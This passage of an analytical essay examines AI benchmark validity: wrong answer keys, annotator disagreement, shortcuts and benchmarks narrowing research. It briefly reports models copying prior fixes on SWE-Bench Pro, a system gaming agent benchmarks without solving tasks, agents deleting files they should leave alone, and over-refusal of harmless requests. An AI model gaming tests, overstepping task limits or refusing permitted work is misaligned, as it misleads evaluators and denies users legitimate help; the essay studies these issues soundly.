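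Problems with a single numerical answer are fairly easy to mark, though a person has to supply the number. Software repairs are checked with automatic tests, which can reject a good repair or accept a bad one. Translation leaves more room for argument. In Spanish, "The doctor arrived" becomes "el doctor llegó" if the doctor is a man and "la doctora llegó" if the doctor is a woman, but the English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender.

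Judging quality is even harder. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently labelled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the data. People may also want different things from a summary of the same court ruling if one is a lawyer and the other a journalist, yet Subramonian and colleagues note that summarisation benchmarks contain only one reference summary per text, and that some of these summaries are better than others.

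### When the answer key is wrong

Even tasks that are easy to mark can have faulty answer keys. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, which typically take a researcher several hours. But in May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed 12.

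The error rate was similar in the hardest tier (19 of 50) and the others (128 of 300), so extreme difficulty doesn't explain the errors. Secrecy may be part of the reason, because Epoch has published only twelve of the problems. Withholding the rest helps keep them out of training data, but it also means few outsiders could have spotted the mistakes.

Two audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions, produced very different figures. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely examined 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole collection, accepted only 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left the other 689 as uncertain.

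The error rate was 16% in one audit and 73% in the other, but the teams counted different things. Yeadon and colleagues counted wrong reference answers in one subject. Zhai and colleagues also looked for ambiguous wording and misleading notation, and they held back any question they could not settle. An error rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor explains what counts as an error. After the revisions, eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

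Auditing benchmarks at scale takes a lot of expert time, so some researchers now use AI. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, excluding benchmarks whose marking is inherently subjective. The auditor reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety (42.2%) and medicine (41.5%). Even in mathematics, about 65% of the major faults were in the instructions, so unclear questions caused more of them than wrong answers did.

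The automated auditor makes mistakes too, so its estimate that 25.7% of tasks have a major fault is rough and could be wrong in either direction. When people reviewed 56 of its major findings, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held everywhere, the estimate would drop to about 19%, although the sample came from only 12 benchmarks. The auditor also missed 7 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had fixed independently.

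Many audits start from the questions that models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked the multiple-choice questions in several statistics exams that no model, or only one, had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a high school exam with 25 such questions. This is an efficient way to search, but it can't find a wrong key that matches most models' answers. Such audits will therefore tend to raise scores, because they remove faults that lower scores and leave in place those that raise them.

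### When a score is too good

As with SimpleQA's faulty items, wrong answers in the key limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If the key to a 100-question test has 10 wrong answers, a model that gets everything right will score 90. A model that scores 95 must have given the key's wrong answer at least five times. It might have learned the same misconception as the question writer, or it might have seen the key in training. Either way, the extra marks don't show that it is better than the model that scored 90.

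SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems. The model reads a description of a bug in a real project and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the result. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

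That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could fairly pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models already scored 80.9%. Some of the 82 may have been extremely difficult rather than impossible, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the project had added it, so its training data evidently included the project's later history.

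OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair can pass.

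OpenAI has an interest in these results, because its own models are evaluated on these tasks and a model's failure reflects less badly on its developer if the task is at fault. But some of the faults it reports, such as lax tests, would have inflated scores. The human engineers also judged more tasks to be broken than the AI-assisted review did, 249 compared with 200.

### When more than one answer is right

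In many of the faulty software problems, the tests accepted only one of several good solutions. One SWE-bench Verified problem asks the model to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests look for a function called "get_annotation", the name the original programmer used, but the description never mentions it. A model could solve the problem, give the function another name, and fail. In OpenAI's audit, 35.5% of the problems had tests that enforced such unstated details. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, also attribute some apparent failures of AI agents to rigid scoring scripts. They report that an AI audit of 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15, so expense is now a weak reason to skip such an audit.

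Yeadon and colleagues found a similar problem in physics. One question about metal fatigue requires a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, and a model that picks it is marked wrong. The designer could fix this by stating the number in the question.

Better wording doesn't always resolve disagreement about the correct answer. In natural language inference, people decide whether one sentence follows from another. The second sentence is usually defined as following if a typical reader of the first would infer that it is most likely true, but readers differ. Researchers used to treat these differences as noise and take a majority vote or an average.

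In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether that was justified. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair, using a slider that ran from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", on whether the second sentence was true given the first. For example, if the first sentence says a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she is definitely outside, but there is no information about whether her hair is brown. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

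If disagreement is only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. If people understand the pair in different ways, the ratings may form two or more clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and used the others to fit two statistical models, one with a single cluster and one that could have several. They checked which model better predicted the ten they had set aside.

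The extra clusters made no difference for most pairs. When they did, they usually improved the predictions, so the split among the first group of raters reappeared among people whose ratings were not used to fit the statistical model. Random carelessness would not produce that pattern. The disagreement also persisted when raters saw more or less context. The study therefore supports the conclusion that a single answer is adequate for most pairs but hides a real division of opinion on some.

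### Scoring an item on which people disagree

In strict logic, "Some of the guests left early" doesn't imply that not all of them did, because "some" is still true if everybody left. In conversation, most people would assume that a few guests stayed. If 100 annotators judged whether the implication holds, 60 might say it does and 40 might say it doesn't.

A benchmark with a majority key records "follows" as the right answer and ignores the 40. Another option is to ask each model for a probability and compare it with the annotators' split. One common measure adds up the differences for each answer. If a model gives "follows" a probability of 99%, its distance from the annotators is

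|0.99 − 0.60| + |0.01 − 0.40| = 0.78

where 0 would be a perfect match. The two methods can rank models differently:

| Model | Probability of "follows" | Scored by majority | Distance from the annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | right | 0.78 |
| B | 60% | right | 0.00 |
| C | 45% | wrong | 0.30 |

Model A scores higher than Model C under the majority key, although C is much closer to what people think. Models A and B also score the same under this key, even though A treats a divisive question as nearly certain.

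The majority answer can also depend on which annotators the designer asks. If 60% of all potential annotators think the sentence follows and the designer asks only five of them, there is about a 32% chance that most of the five will say it doesn't. The benchmark would then mark A and B wrong and C right.

Answer keys set by majority vote also make comparisons with people misleading. If annotators split 60–40 on every item in a test, the average annotator would score 60%, while a model that always predicted the majority answer would score 100%. The model's higher score would show that it can predict the more common opinion, not that it understands language better than people do.

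Researchers have developed several ways to preserve disagreement among annotators. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) scores models in two ways besides checking them against the majority. One measures whether a model is least certain where people disagree most, using the variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who choose a label. The other measures the gap between the model's predicted split and the real one. Variance isn't enough because a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split both have a variance of 0.24, so a model could get the majority backwards and still match the variance exactly. *STABLEVAL* (2026) aims to keep rankings of AI systems stable when annotators vary.

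Keeping the disagreement among annotators has drawbacks. Five annotators can only produce splits such as 60–40 or 80–20, so a designer who wants to score models on the split needs many more people per item. A split can also come from careless annotators or bad instructions. Palomaki and colleagues, cited by Subramonian and colleagues, argue that tasks allow some acceptable variation but that some annotations are still plainly unacceptable. For a question with a factual answer, the split is irrelevant. If 40% of physicists misread a problem, a model should not get credit for giving their wrong answer a 40% probability.

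### Right answers reached the wrong way

A model can also reach an undisputed answer by a method that nobody would accept. Suppose a model has learned to say that one sentence follows from another whenever all the words in the first appear in the second. It will correctly say that "The pilot thanked the senator" follows from "The pilot thanked the senator yesterday". But it will also wrongly say that "The senator thanked the pilot" follows.

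McCoy and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this sort in 2019. According to Subramonian and colleagues, models that did extremely well on standard inference benchmarks failed on a controlled set of items where rules of thumb about sentence structure didn't work. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so the result is mostly of historical interest, but designers can still use the technique by including items for which the shortcut and the intended capability lead to different answers.

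AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, have more ways to score on a task without solving it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such weaknesses and reached near-perfect scores on most of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent did the work, although a deliberate attack like this doesn't prove that published scores are false. Repairs to four of the benchmarks cut the share of tasks open to this kind of abuse from nearly all to under 10%.

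Copying an existing fix is a problem on SWE-Bench Pro because people use the score to predict how a model will handle new bugs, which have no fix to copy. In ordinary work, a programmer who finds that a colleague has already fixed a bug should use that fix.

The method matters little if someone can check each result and needs nothing else from the model. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, so it makes no difference whether the model found them with a clever algorithm or a lucky guess. The method matters more to a company that can't check every answer, because it relies on the test score to predict how often the model will be right, and a shortcut that worked on the test may fail on the company's own data.

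Sometimes people want the working as well as the answer, as a teacher does, or a mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true. The method also matters when it does damage, for example if an agent finishes a task by deleting files it was supposed to leave alone. A designer can include these requirements in the definition of a correct solution, but a benchmark that scores only the final answer won't enforce them.

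In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, three leading models of early 2026 each wrote step-by-step solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 237 solutions, 154 (65%) had the right final answer, but 24 of those contained a false step. Counting only the solutions that were right from start to finish lowers the score to 55% (130 solutions). The false steps were the models' own errors, not ones planted for the study.

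Judging a solution's working is much harder than judging its final answer. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two AI models. For solutions with both labels, the two agreed on whether the final answer was right 95.6% of the time, and on whether there was an error anywhere 79.3% of the time. When both reported an error, they named the same step only 51.4% of the time. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions that had right answers but false steps. The drop from 65% to 55% is therefore less certain than the 65% itself, and a designer who marks the method should expect more disputes about the marks.

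### Who decides what is correct?

Experts seem the obvious choice for settling disputes in physics and software, where a popular vote would be a poor way to find the right answer. But experts make mistakes, as the errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified show, so their work still needs to be audited. Sometimes experts can't resolve a disagreement, which is one of the reasons Zhai and colleagues give for leaving questions in their uncertain set.

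For language tasks, it is less clear that experts should decide. Zaenen and colleagues argued in 2005 that natural language inference needed a more precise definition that separates what a sentence strictly implies from what it only suggests. Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, because models should draw the inferences that people draw in everyday life. Under strict logic, the correct answer for the sentence about the guests would be "doesn't follow", but ordinary readers would probably answer "follows". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski report that researchers never formally settled the question but have mostly moved towards Manning's view.

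The term "ordinary readers" doesn't specify which readers. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recruited theirs online from five English-speaking countries. Subramonian and colleagues criticize benchmark papers for often aiming for performance "on par with humans" without specifying which humans. One paper they quote did specify "normally-abled adults whose first language is English".

The choice matters most when the answer depends on people's experience. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic dialects, notes that annotators' beliefs and identities can affect what they find offensive. Suppose 100 people judge whether a remark is demeaning, and 10 of them belong to the group it targets. Nine of those 10 say yes, as do 18 of the other 90. That makes 27% in total, so an answer key based on the majority vote would label the remark not demeaning. Scoring models against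 the percentage who said yes doesn't solve the problem, because 27% doesn't show that the targeted group was nearly unanimous.

Subramonian and colleagues would give priority to the people the remark targets. They argue that treating all sides in such a dispute as equal isn't neutral, because it dismisses marginalised people's experiences and preserves existing power inequalities. They add that popular benchmarks influence research funding and where companies deploy language technology, so the people overruled on an answer key may also be affected by the systems built around it.

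This argument is convincing for a question such as whether a remark is demeaning, since the people it targets often know things about its use and effects that others don't. It is weaker as a general rule, because members of a group disagree with one another, people may dispute who counts as marginalised, and somebody still has to choose who speaks for the group. The argument also has little bearing on whether a physics answer is right, although it may be relevant to which questions the benchmark includes.

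The designer can also publish separate results for different groups. In the example above, they would report 90% for the targeted group and 20% for everyone else, and would need to recruit more than ten people from the group to make the first figure reliable. A company could then decide whose judgement matters for its product, and others could criticise that decision. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes a similar approach, called perspectivism, which keeps annotators' differing opinions instead of reducing them to one label. But separate results don't remove the need to choose, because a content filter has to either block the remark or let it through.

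Users are often the best judges of whether an answer was useful to them, but they may not be able to tell whether it was true. For example, a patient can say whether a chatbot explained a diagnosis clearly, but a doctor is better able to judge whether the explanation was correct. A designer who wants to measure both usefulness and correctness could ask users only about the first and experts only about the second.

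### What would it mean to solve a task?

Subramonian and colleagues also ask designers to describe accurately what it would mean to "solve" the task. A perfect score is the right target only if the answer key is correct. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%, and designers could publish an estimate of this ceiling with the benchmark. Solving a set of physics questions could also mean either getting the right answers or getting them through sound reasoning, and the models that Yeadon and colleagues tested scored ten points lower by the second standard than by the first.

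For natural language inference, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to predict the full range of plausible human judgements. A model would then have to recognise that people are split over the guests who left early, not just pick the more popular answer. This is a better target than the majority answer if the aim is to model how people understand language. But a person who asks a chatbot whether a clause in a contract applies to them may still want a definite answer, or at least an explanation of the competing readings.

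Solving summarisation is even harder to define, because no list of correct summaries could be complete. A designer could set a narrower goal, such as that lawyers find a model's summaries of court rulings as accurate and useful as those written by experienced clerks. People could test whether a model met that goal, and a journalist who wanted something else from a summary would know that the result didn't apply to them.

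## Does a benchmark shut out other ways of understanding a task?

If a test of whether lawyers like a model's summaries of court rulings became the standard test of summarisation, developers would build summarisers for lawyers. This would affect even a journalist who ignored the scores. Because of this worry, Subramonian and colleagues include two questions for designers about how the benchmark might confine "progress" to one conception of the task and whether it leaves room for alternatives.

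A popular benchmark can make other ways of understanding a task harder to pursue, even if nobody intended that, though no benchmark can stop people from thinking about the task differently.

### How one version of a task takes over

Researchers often pick a benchmark because it is free, large and easy to score, and they publish their results. The next team then has a reason to use it too, because they can compare their score with the published ones. After a few years, researchers who use a different test have few results to compare theirs with, and reviewers may ask for the usual score anyway.

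Funders who want evidence of progress can look at benchmark scores, so approaches that score well attract more researchers, better software and more computing power. Those researchers study the mistakes earlier models made on the benchmark and design the next model to avoid them. Newcomers learn what the task is by working on the benchmark, until the task's name comes to mean the benchmark's version of it.

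Social scientists use the term "path dependence" when early choices make it harder to switch later, even for people who would now choose differently. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) argues that path dependence makes some kinds of model look better than others partly because more people have worked on them.

Researchers do converge on a few datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) identified the datasets used in a large sample of papers. In every field, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular, and nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of recordings made from a car. Researchers may be locked in to these datasets, or a handful of good datasets may cover what most of them want to study.

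### What happened to question answering

Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, "arguably radically shifted" practitioners' idea of question answering from open-ended information retrieval to reading comprehension. In open-ended retrieval, a system has to search a large collection of documents for the answer, whereas in reading comprehension it is given a passage that contains the answer.

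When SQuAD appeared in 2016, the field already had several ideas of its task. The older conception was well established. TREC, an annual evaluation of search technology, had tested open-ended question answering since 1999, and IBM used many of the resulting methods in Watson, its system for playing the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. For reading comprehension, Hirschman and colleagues had put together 600 questions from primary-school reading tests in 1999, and two very large datasets came out in 2015. Many other researchers had moved to a third approach, in which a system looks up answers in a structured database of facts.

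SQuAD's main attraction was its size, because neural networks need a lot of examples. It had 107,785 questions, while two earlier datasets based on search logs had 3,047 and 1,479. It was also easy to mark because every answer was a stretch of text from the passage, a benefit that Rajpurkar and colleagues mention. Their model scored 51.0% on a measure of how many words its answers shared with the reference answers, and another team reached 70.3% within four months. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, models passed the human score in September 2018.

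Rival benchmarks appeared within months. *NewsQA* (2016) offered harder questions about news articles but kept the same format of a passage and an answer taken from it. MS MARCO, also from 2016, changed the format much more. According to *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), MS MARCO's first 100,000 questions came from people using Microsoft's search engine or voice assistant, and human editors wrote the answers in their own words. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) adds that the model received several passages, some of them irrelevant, and that some questions had no answer.

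Open-ended retrieval soon came back too. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, objected that giving a system the relevant passage was unrealistic if the aim was to answer questions on any subject. They kept SQuAD's questions but removed the passages, so their system had to search about five million Wikipedia articles. The search step returned five articles per question. For 77.8% of the questions, at least one of the five contained the answer, so even a perfect reading step would have failed on the rest.

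The same paper shows how a dataset's format can influence methods. The part of the system that read the articles had to learn from questions paired with passages, which SQuAD supplied. Chen and colleagues' three other datasets contained only questions and answers, so the team had to match passages to the questions automatically. It was easier to train a SQuAD-style reader and put a search engine in front of it.

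*Question Answering over Curated and Open Web Sources* (2020) credits SQuAD and a later benchmark, HotpotQA, with restarting work on open-ended question answering. It also reports that, as a result, most approaches in natural language processing had taken the form of reading comprehension. *Retrieving and Reading* (2021) describes success at reading comprehension as a crucial step towards open-ended systems.

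The record therefore supports a claim of influence, but not of a radical shift. SQuAD's popularity strengthened reading comprehension research and influenced open-ended retrieval, which many people came to treat as finding a passage and then reading it. It didn't drive open-ended retrieval out. Approaches that divide the work differently may have lost support, but none of these papers counts the projects that researchers dropped or never started.

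### The critics' case

Raji, Bender and colleagues argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that the trouble starts when people treat a benchmark as a measure of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues see the same problem in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). They argue that the makers of such collections choose easily available tasks without a theory of the ability they want to measure.

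A thousand voters can represent millions in an opinion poll because the pollster knows who the voters are and can draw a random sample of them. The few thousand items in a benchmark of language understanding can't be chosen this way, because nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language, and people disagree about what should be on it. Adding more items of the same kinds wouldn't solve this.

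The argument is much weaker against narrow tests. A bank that wants to transcribe its customers' phone calls can test a system on a sample of those calls. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, and they point out that researchers first developed them for practical tasks of this sort.

A general name also makes alternatives harder to argue for. If people accept that GLUE measures general language understanding, then someone who thinks the benchmark should include long conversations seems to be asking for a specialized addition, when they may have a different idea of what understanding is.

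Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare benchmarks with IQ tests. "Intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, so choosing the tasks for an IQ test means deciding which abilities are worth having. Benchmark designers make similar choices. For example, HELM tested whether models could detect toxic language, while GLUE did not.

The comparison also explains how using a test can produce results that seem to confirm it. Suppose a school gives better teaching to pupils with high IQ scores. Those pupils will probably do better later, and the test will look like a good predictor even if the teaching caused the improvement. Similarly, neural networks score well on current benchmarks, attract investment and then score even better. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty with explicit probabilities, would do after the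 same amount of work.

The comparison with IQ tests has limits. A low IQ score can harm the child who took the test, while a low benchmark score mostly harms the people who work on the method. Neural networks are also useful for many things outside the benchmarks, so their success is probably not just a self-fulfilling prophecy. They may be the better approach, but benchmarks may still exaggerate their lead.

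In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) trace the problem through the history of AI. Until the late 1980s, researchers pursued many theories and judged one another's work mainly through peer review and debate. After disappointing results led to funding cuts, the US government steered the field towards measurable progress on military and commercial tasks. Benchmarks measured predictive accuracy and left out other things that scientists value, such as simplicity, efficiency and whether anyone can explain a result. From 2012, large neural networks were the best way to raise accuracy, and other lines of research declined. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, like a farm that grows one very productive crop.

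A related preprint, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, suggests that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other. Deep learning was unusually good at raising accuracy. Its models were also hard to interpret, which made them harder to judge in other ways, so researchers relied more on benchmarks.

This history draws on interviews, archives and computational analyses to make a plausible case that benchmarks helped to narrow the field. It is hard to say by how much, because datasets and computing power were growing over the same years and large technology companies were investing heavily in both. Koch and Peterson include these causes in their account, but a history of one field can't easily show what would have happened with the same computers and different tests.

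Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, ask who gets to choose the target. They apply the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression and find four of its five forms in benchmarking:

- **Exploitation:** many laboratories work to improve a shared score, but the companies that can deploy models on a large scale get most of the benefit.
- **Marginalisation:** work on languages with little digital text attracts little attention, because most popular language-model benchmarks test only English.
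- **Powerlessness:** skilled researchers can compete but have little say over what counts as winning.
- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's standards pass for neutral ones.

Branford and Kraft's clearest example of a standard that became dominant is RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether language models produce toxic text. It relies on Perspective API, an automatic service that rates the toxicity of text. They report that this became the accepted way to measure toxicity despite known biases, and that many researchers based their work on its particular idea of toxicity.

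Branford and Kraft call the injustice "avoidable", a term from the philosopher Maeve McKeown. They mean that nobody set up the system to cause harm, but the most powerful laboratories could change it and haven't. They expect some readers to resist the word "oppression", which may seem strong for the position of a researcher whose benchmark nobody uses. The argument is more persuasive when applied to speakers of neglected languages, who may end up with worse systems. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't measure the amount of research that benchmarks have displaced.

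Similar criticism is common. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. It concludes that benchmarks influence how developers train and use models, as well as measuring them. But the review can't show how often a benchmark commits a field to one understanding of a task, because it selected papers for being critical. It also excluded, by default, papers that propose new benchmarks, which is where most rival understandings would appear.

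### What a shared target made possible

History also supports the defence of benchmarks. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored what became known as the Common Task Framework for speech recognition and machine translation. It combined public training data, competitors working on the same prediction task, and a referee who scored their entries. Raji and colleagues cite an account in which researchers went from updating their results twice a year to checking their experiments every hour.

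Before the US government's FERET programme began in 1993, researchers had published results on a common set of images for only a few face recognition algorithms. Without a shared target, they had no good way to tell which algorithms worked best.

Freiesleben and Zezulka note that DARPA had the authority and money to make the framework standard, and that this helped shift AI research away from symbolic AI, which relied on explicit rules and facts, and toward machine learning. But Koch and Peterson, though concerned about monoculture, conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress largely because the field gave up control of its own agenda. Funders had also already lost patience with free exploration, so it wasn't the obvious alternative.

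A shared benchmark can help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until it achieved striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark the field already understood. Wilson thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such benchmarks.

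AlexNet's success on ImageNet is good evidence that benchmarks can be open to new methods, but weaker evidence that they can be open to new ways of understanding a task. AlexNet used an unfashionable method for a task that everyone accepted, assigning photographs to categories. A researcher who thinks vision is mostly about judging distance and movement can't prove it by scoring well on ImageNet.

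Every test has to adopt some conception of its task, so choosing one is not a fault in itself. The makers of a question answering benchmark, for example, must decide whether to give the system a passage to read, and either choice will disappoint somebody. It is harder to tell whether people with another conception can build their own test and get others to use it.

### When disagreement produces a rival test

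A benchmark can sometimes shut out other ways of understanding a task. SNLI, a benchmark for natural language inference, took its sentences from a single genre, photo captions. Williams and colleagues thought that a model should handle many kinds of text, so in 2018 they published MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference).

MNLI covered a wider range of texts than SNLI but still gave each pair of sentences a single correct label. It therefore made no more allowance than SNLI for pairs on which people reasonably disagree, like those Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied. A successful rival benchmark can broaden one part of how people understand a task while entrenching another.

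In safety testing, a refusal test checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model can get full marks by refusing everything, including a question about how to kill weeds. Researchers who saw this as a failure built over-refusal tests, which count how often a model refuses harmless requests.

Suppose model A declines 99 out of 100 harmful requests and 40 out of 100 harmless ones, while model B declines 95 and 5. A scores higher on the refusal test, by 99 to 95. B scores higher on the over-refusal test, which counts the harmless requests a model doesn't decline, by 95 to 60, and on the average of the two tests, by 95 to 79.5. The over-refusal test is based on a different idea of safe behaviour, in which a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Desai and colleagues' results also support treating the two tests as distinct.

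Both examples show that a popular benchmark doesn't always shut out alternatives. But both omissions were easy to notice. Anyone can see that photo captions are a small part of English, and users complain when a chatbot won't discuss weeds. A gap is likely to last longer if the people it affects don't build models or write papers about them. We also hear mostly about the rivals that succeeded, so we can't tell from them how many failed.

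### How to tell whether a benchmark narrowed research

A benchmark might be popular because it narrowed researchers' interests or because it matched interests they already had. A first step is to measure how concentrated dataset use is, though high concentration fits either explanation. Koch, Denton and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, to track how unevenly research communities used the available datasets (AIhub, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, 2022). The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and approaches 1 if they nearly all use the same one.

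If work on reading comprehension was already growing just as fast before SQuAD was released in June 2016, SQuAD probably followed a trend rather than starting one. The two large reading datasets of 2015 suggest that at least some of the interest predated it.

A comparison group would be even more useful. Imagine that after SQuAD's release, reading comprehension rose from 20% to 60% of question answering papers on English. Over the same years, it rose from 20% to 45% of papers on languages that had no such benchmark. The estimated effect of SQuAD would be

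(60 − 20) − (45 − 20) = 15 percentage points

The rest of the rise would reflect changes that affected everybody, such as better neural networks. Even the 15-point estimate would be uncertain. Researchers working on other languages also read papers about SQuAD, which would make the estimate too low, while English might have attracted more work on reading comprehension for unrelated reasons, which would make it too high.

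Researchers should also count the papers on each approach, not just measure its share of the total. If open-ended retrieval goes from 60 of 100 papers to 90 of 300, its share falls by half even though the number of papers grows by half. That looks more like a new area growing beside an old one than an old one closing down.

Direct evidence of displacement would be the most convincing. Reviewers' reports could show whether authors had to add a standard score to a paper about something else. Grant applications could show which projects lost funding, and interviews could reveal why people changed direction. Watching what happens when a standard disappears would also help. Branford and Kraft report that Perspective API will soon shut down. If researchers then adopt several different definitions of toxicity, they were probably using the old one for convenience.

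### What a designer can do

The easiest precaution is to choose a name that claims no more than the benchmark tests. SQuAD stands for Stanford Question Answering Dataset, but the SQuAD paper describes it as a test of reading comprehension and discusses open-ended question answering separately. Someone who saw only the name on a leaderboard would not know this. "Stanford Passage Reading Dataset" would have been more accurate. For the same reason, designers should present scores with a list of what the benchmark leaves out, and not confine that list to a section on limitations.

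Designers can also test several conceptions of a task side by side. This can take little extra work. Chen and colleagues, for example, used the same SQuAD questions with and without the passages. If a model scored 85% with the passages and 40% without them, readers could choose the figure that matched their idea of question answering. HELM goes further by reporting many measures for many uses. But reporting several results makes it harder to name a winner, and people who want one may average the results and lose the distinction between conceptions.

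A designer can change a benchmark's conception of the task in later versions. SQuAD 2.0, released in 2018, added 53,775 questions that the passage doesn't answer, so models also had to recognise when a question was unanswerable. The plan for HELM from the start was to keep revising its selection of tasks. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, but designers can run some of the same models on both to show how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

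Outside participation helps only if outsiders can change what the benchmark measures. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, the public votes on which of two answers is better. Branford and Kraft discuss the criticism that these sites let companies use free labour to improve their products while giving voters no room to debate the criteria. A designer could instead invite proposals for new tasks or scoring rules, pay the people who develop them and publish the reasons for rejecting any proposal.

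None of this lets a designer control what happens after release. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept that individuals acting alone are unlikely to overcome path dependence, and suggest that funders avoid concentrating on approaches that are already popular. Conferences could help by accepting results on an unfamiliar test when researchers explain what the usual one misses.

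## What does a high score show beyond the test?

A model that scores 87% on GPQA has answered about 390 of its 448 science questions correctly. If its developer announces that the model "reasons at graduate level", that claim also covers questions outside GPQA, problems that aren't multiple-choice, and perhaps graduates' laboratory work. Checking each step of the argument from the score to the claim, as Kane advised, helps to find where the 390 right answers stop supporting it.

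### How precise is the score?

If GPQA's 448 questions are a random sample of the ones its makers might have used, the 95% margin of error on a score of 87% is

1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13 / 448) = 0.031

or about 3 points either way, so a reasonable range is 84% to 90%. Developers often report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and the same score would then have a margin of 4.7 points.

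The margin of error covers only luck in the choice of questions. A model may also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but running 448 questions ten times is still less informative than running 4,480 different questions once.

Some of the right answers will be lucky guesses, because GPQA offers four options per question. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 87% then means *k* is about 83%. Models can often rule out an option or two, which makes their guesses better than random, so the share they could answer without the options may be even lower.

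Comparing two models takes a separate calculation because both answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 390 right and model B gets 381, a difference of two points. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points. But if they differ on only 25 questions, of which A gets 17 right and B gets 8, the margin falls to about 2.2 points. A's lead is still just within that margin, and a few hundred more questions could settle whether A is better.

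### Has the model seen the questions?

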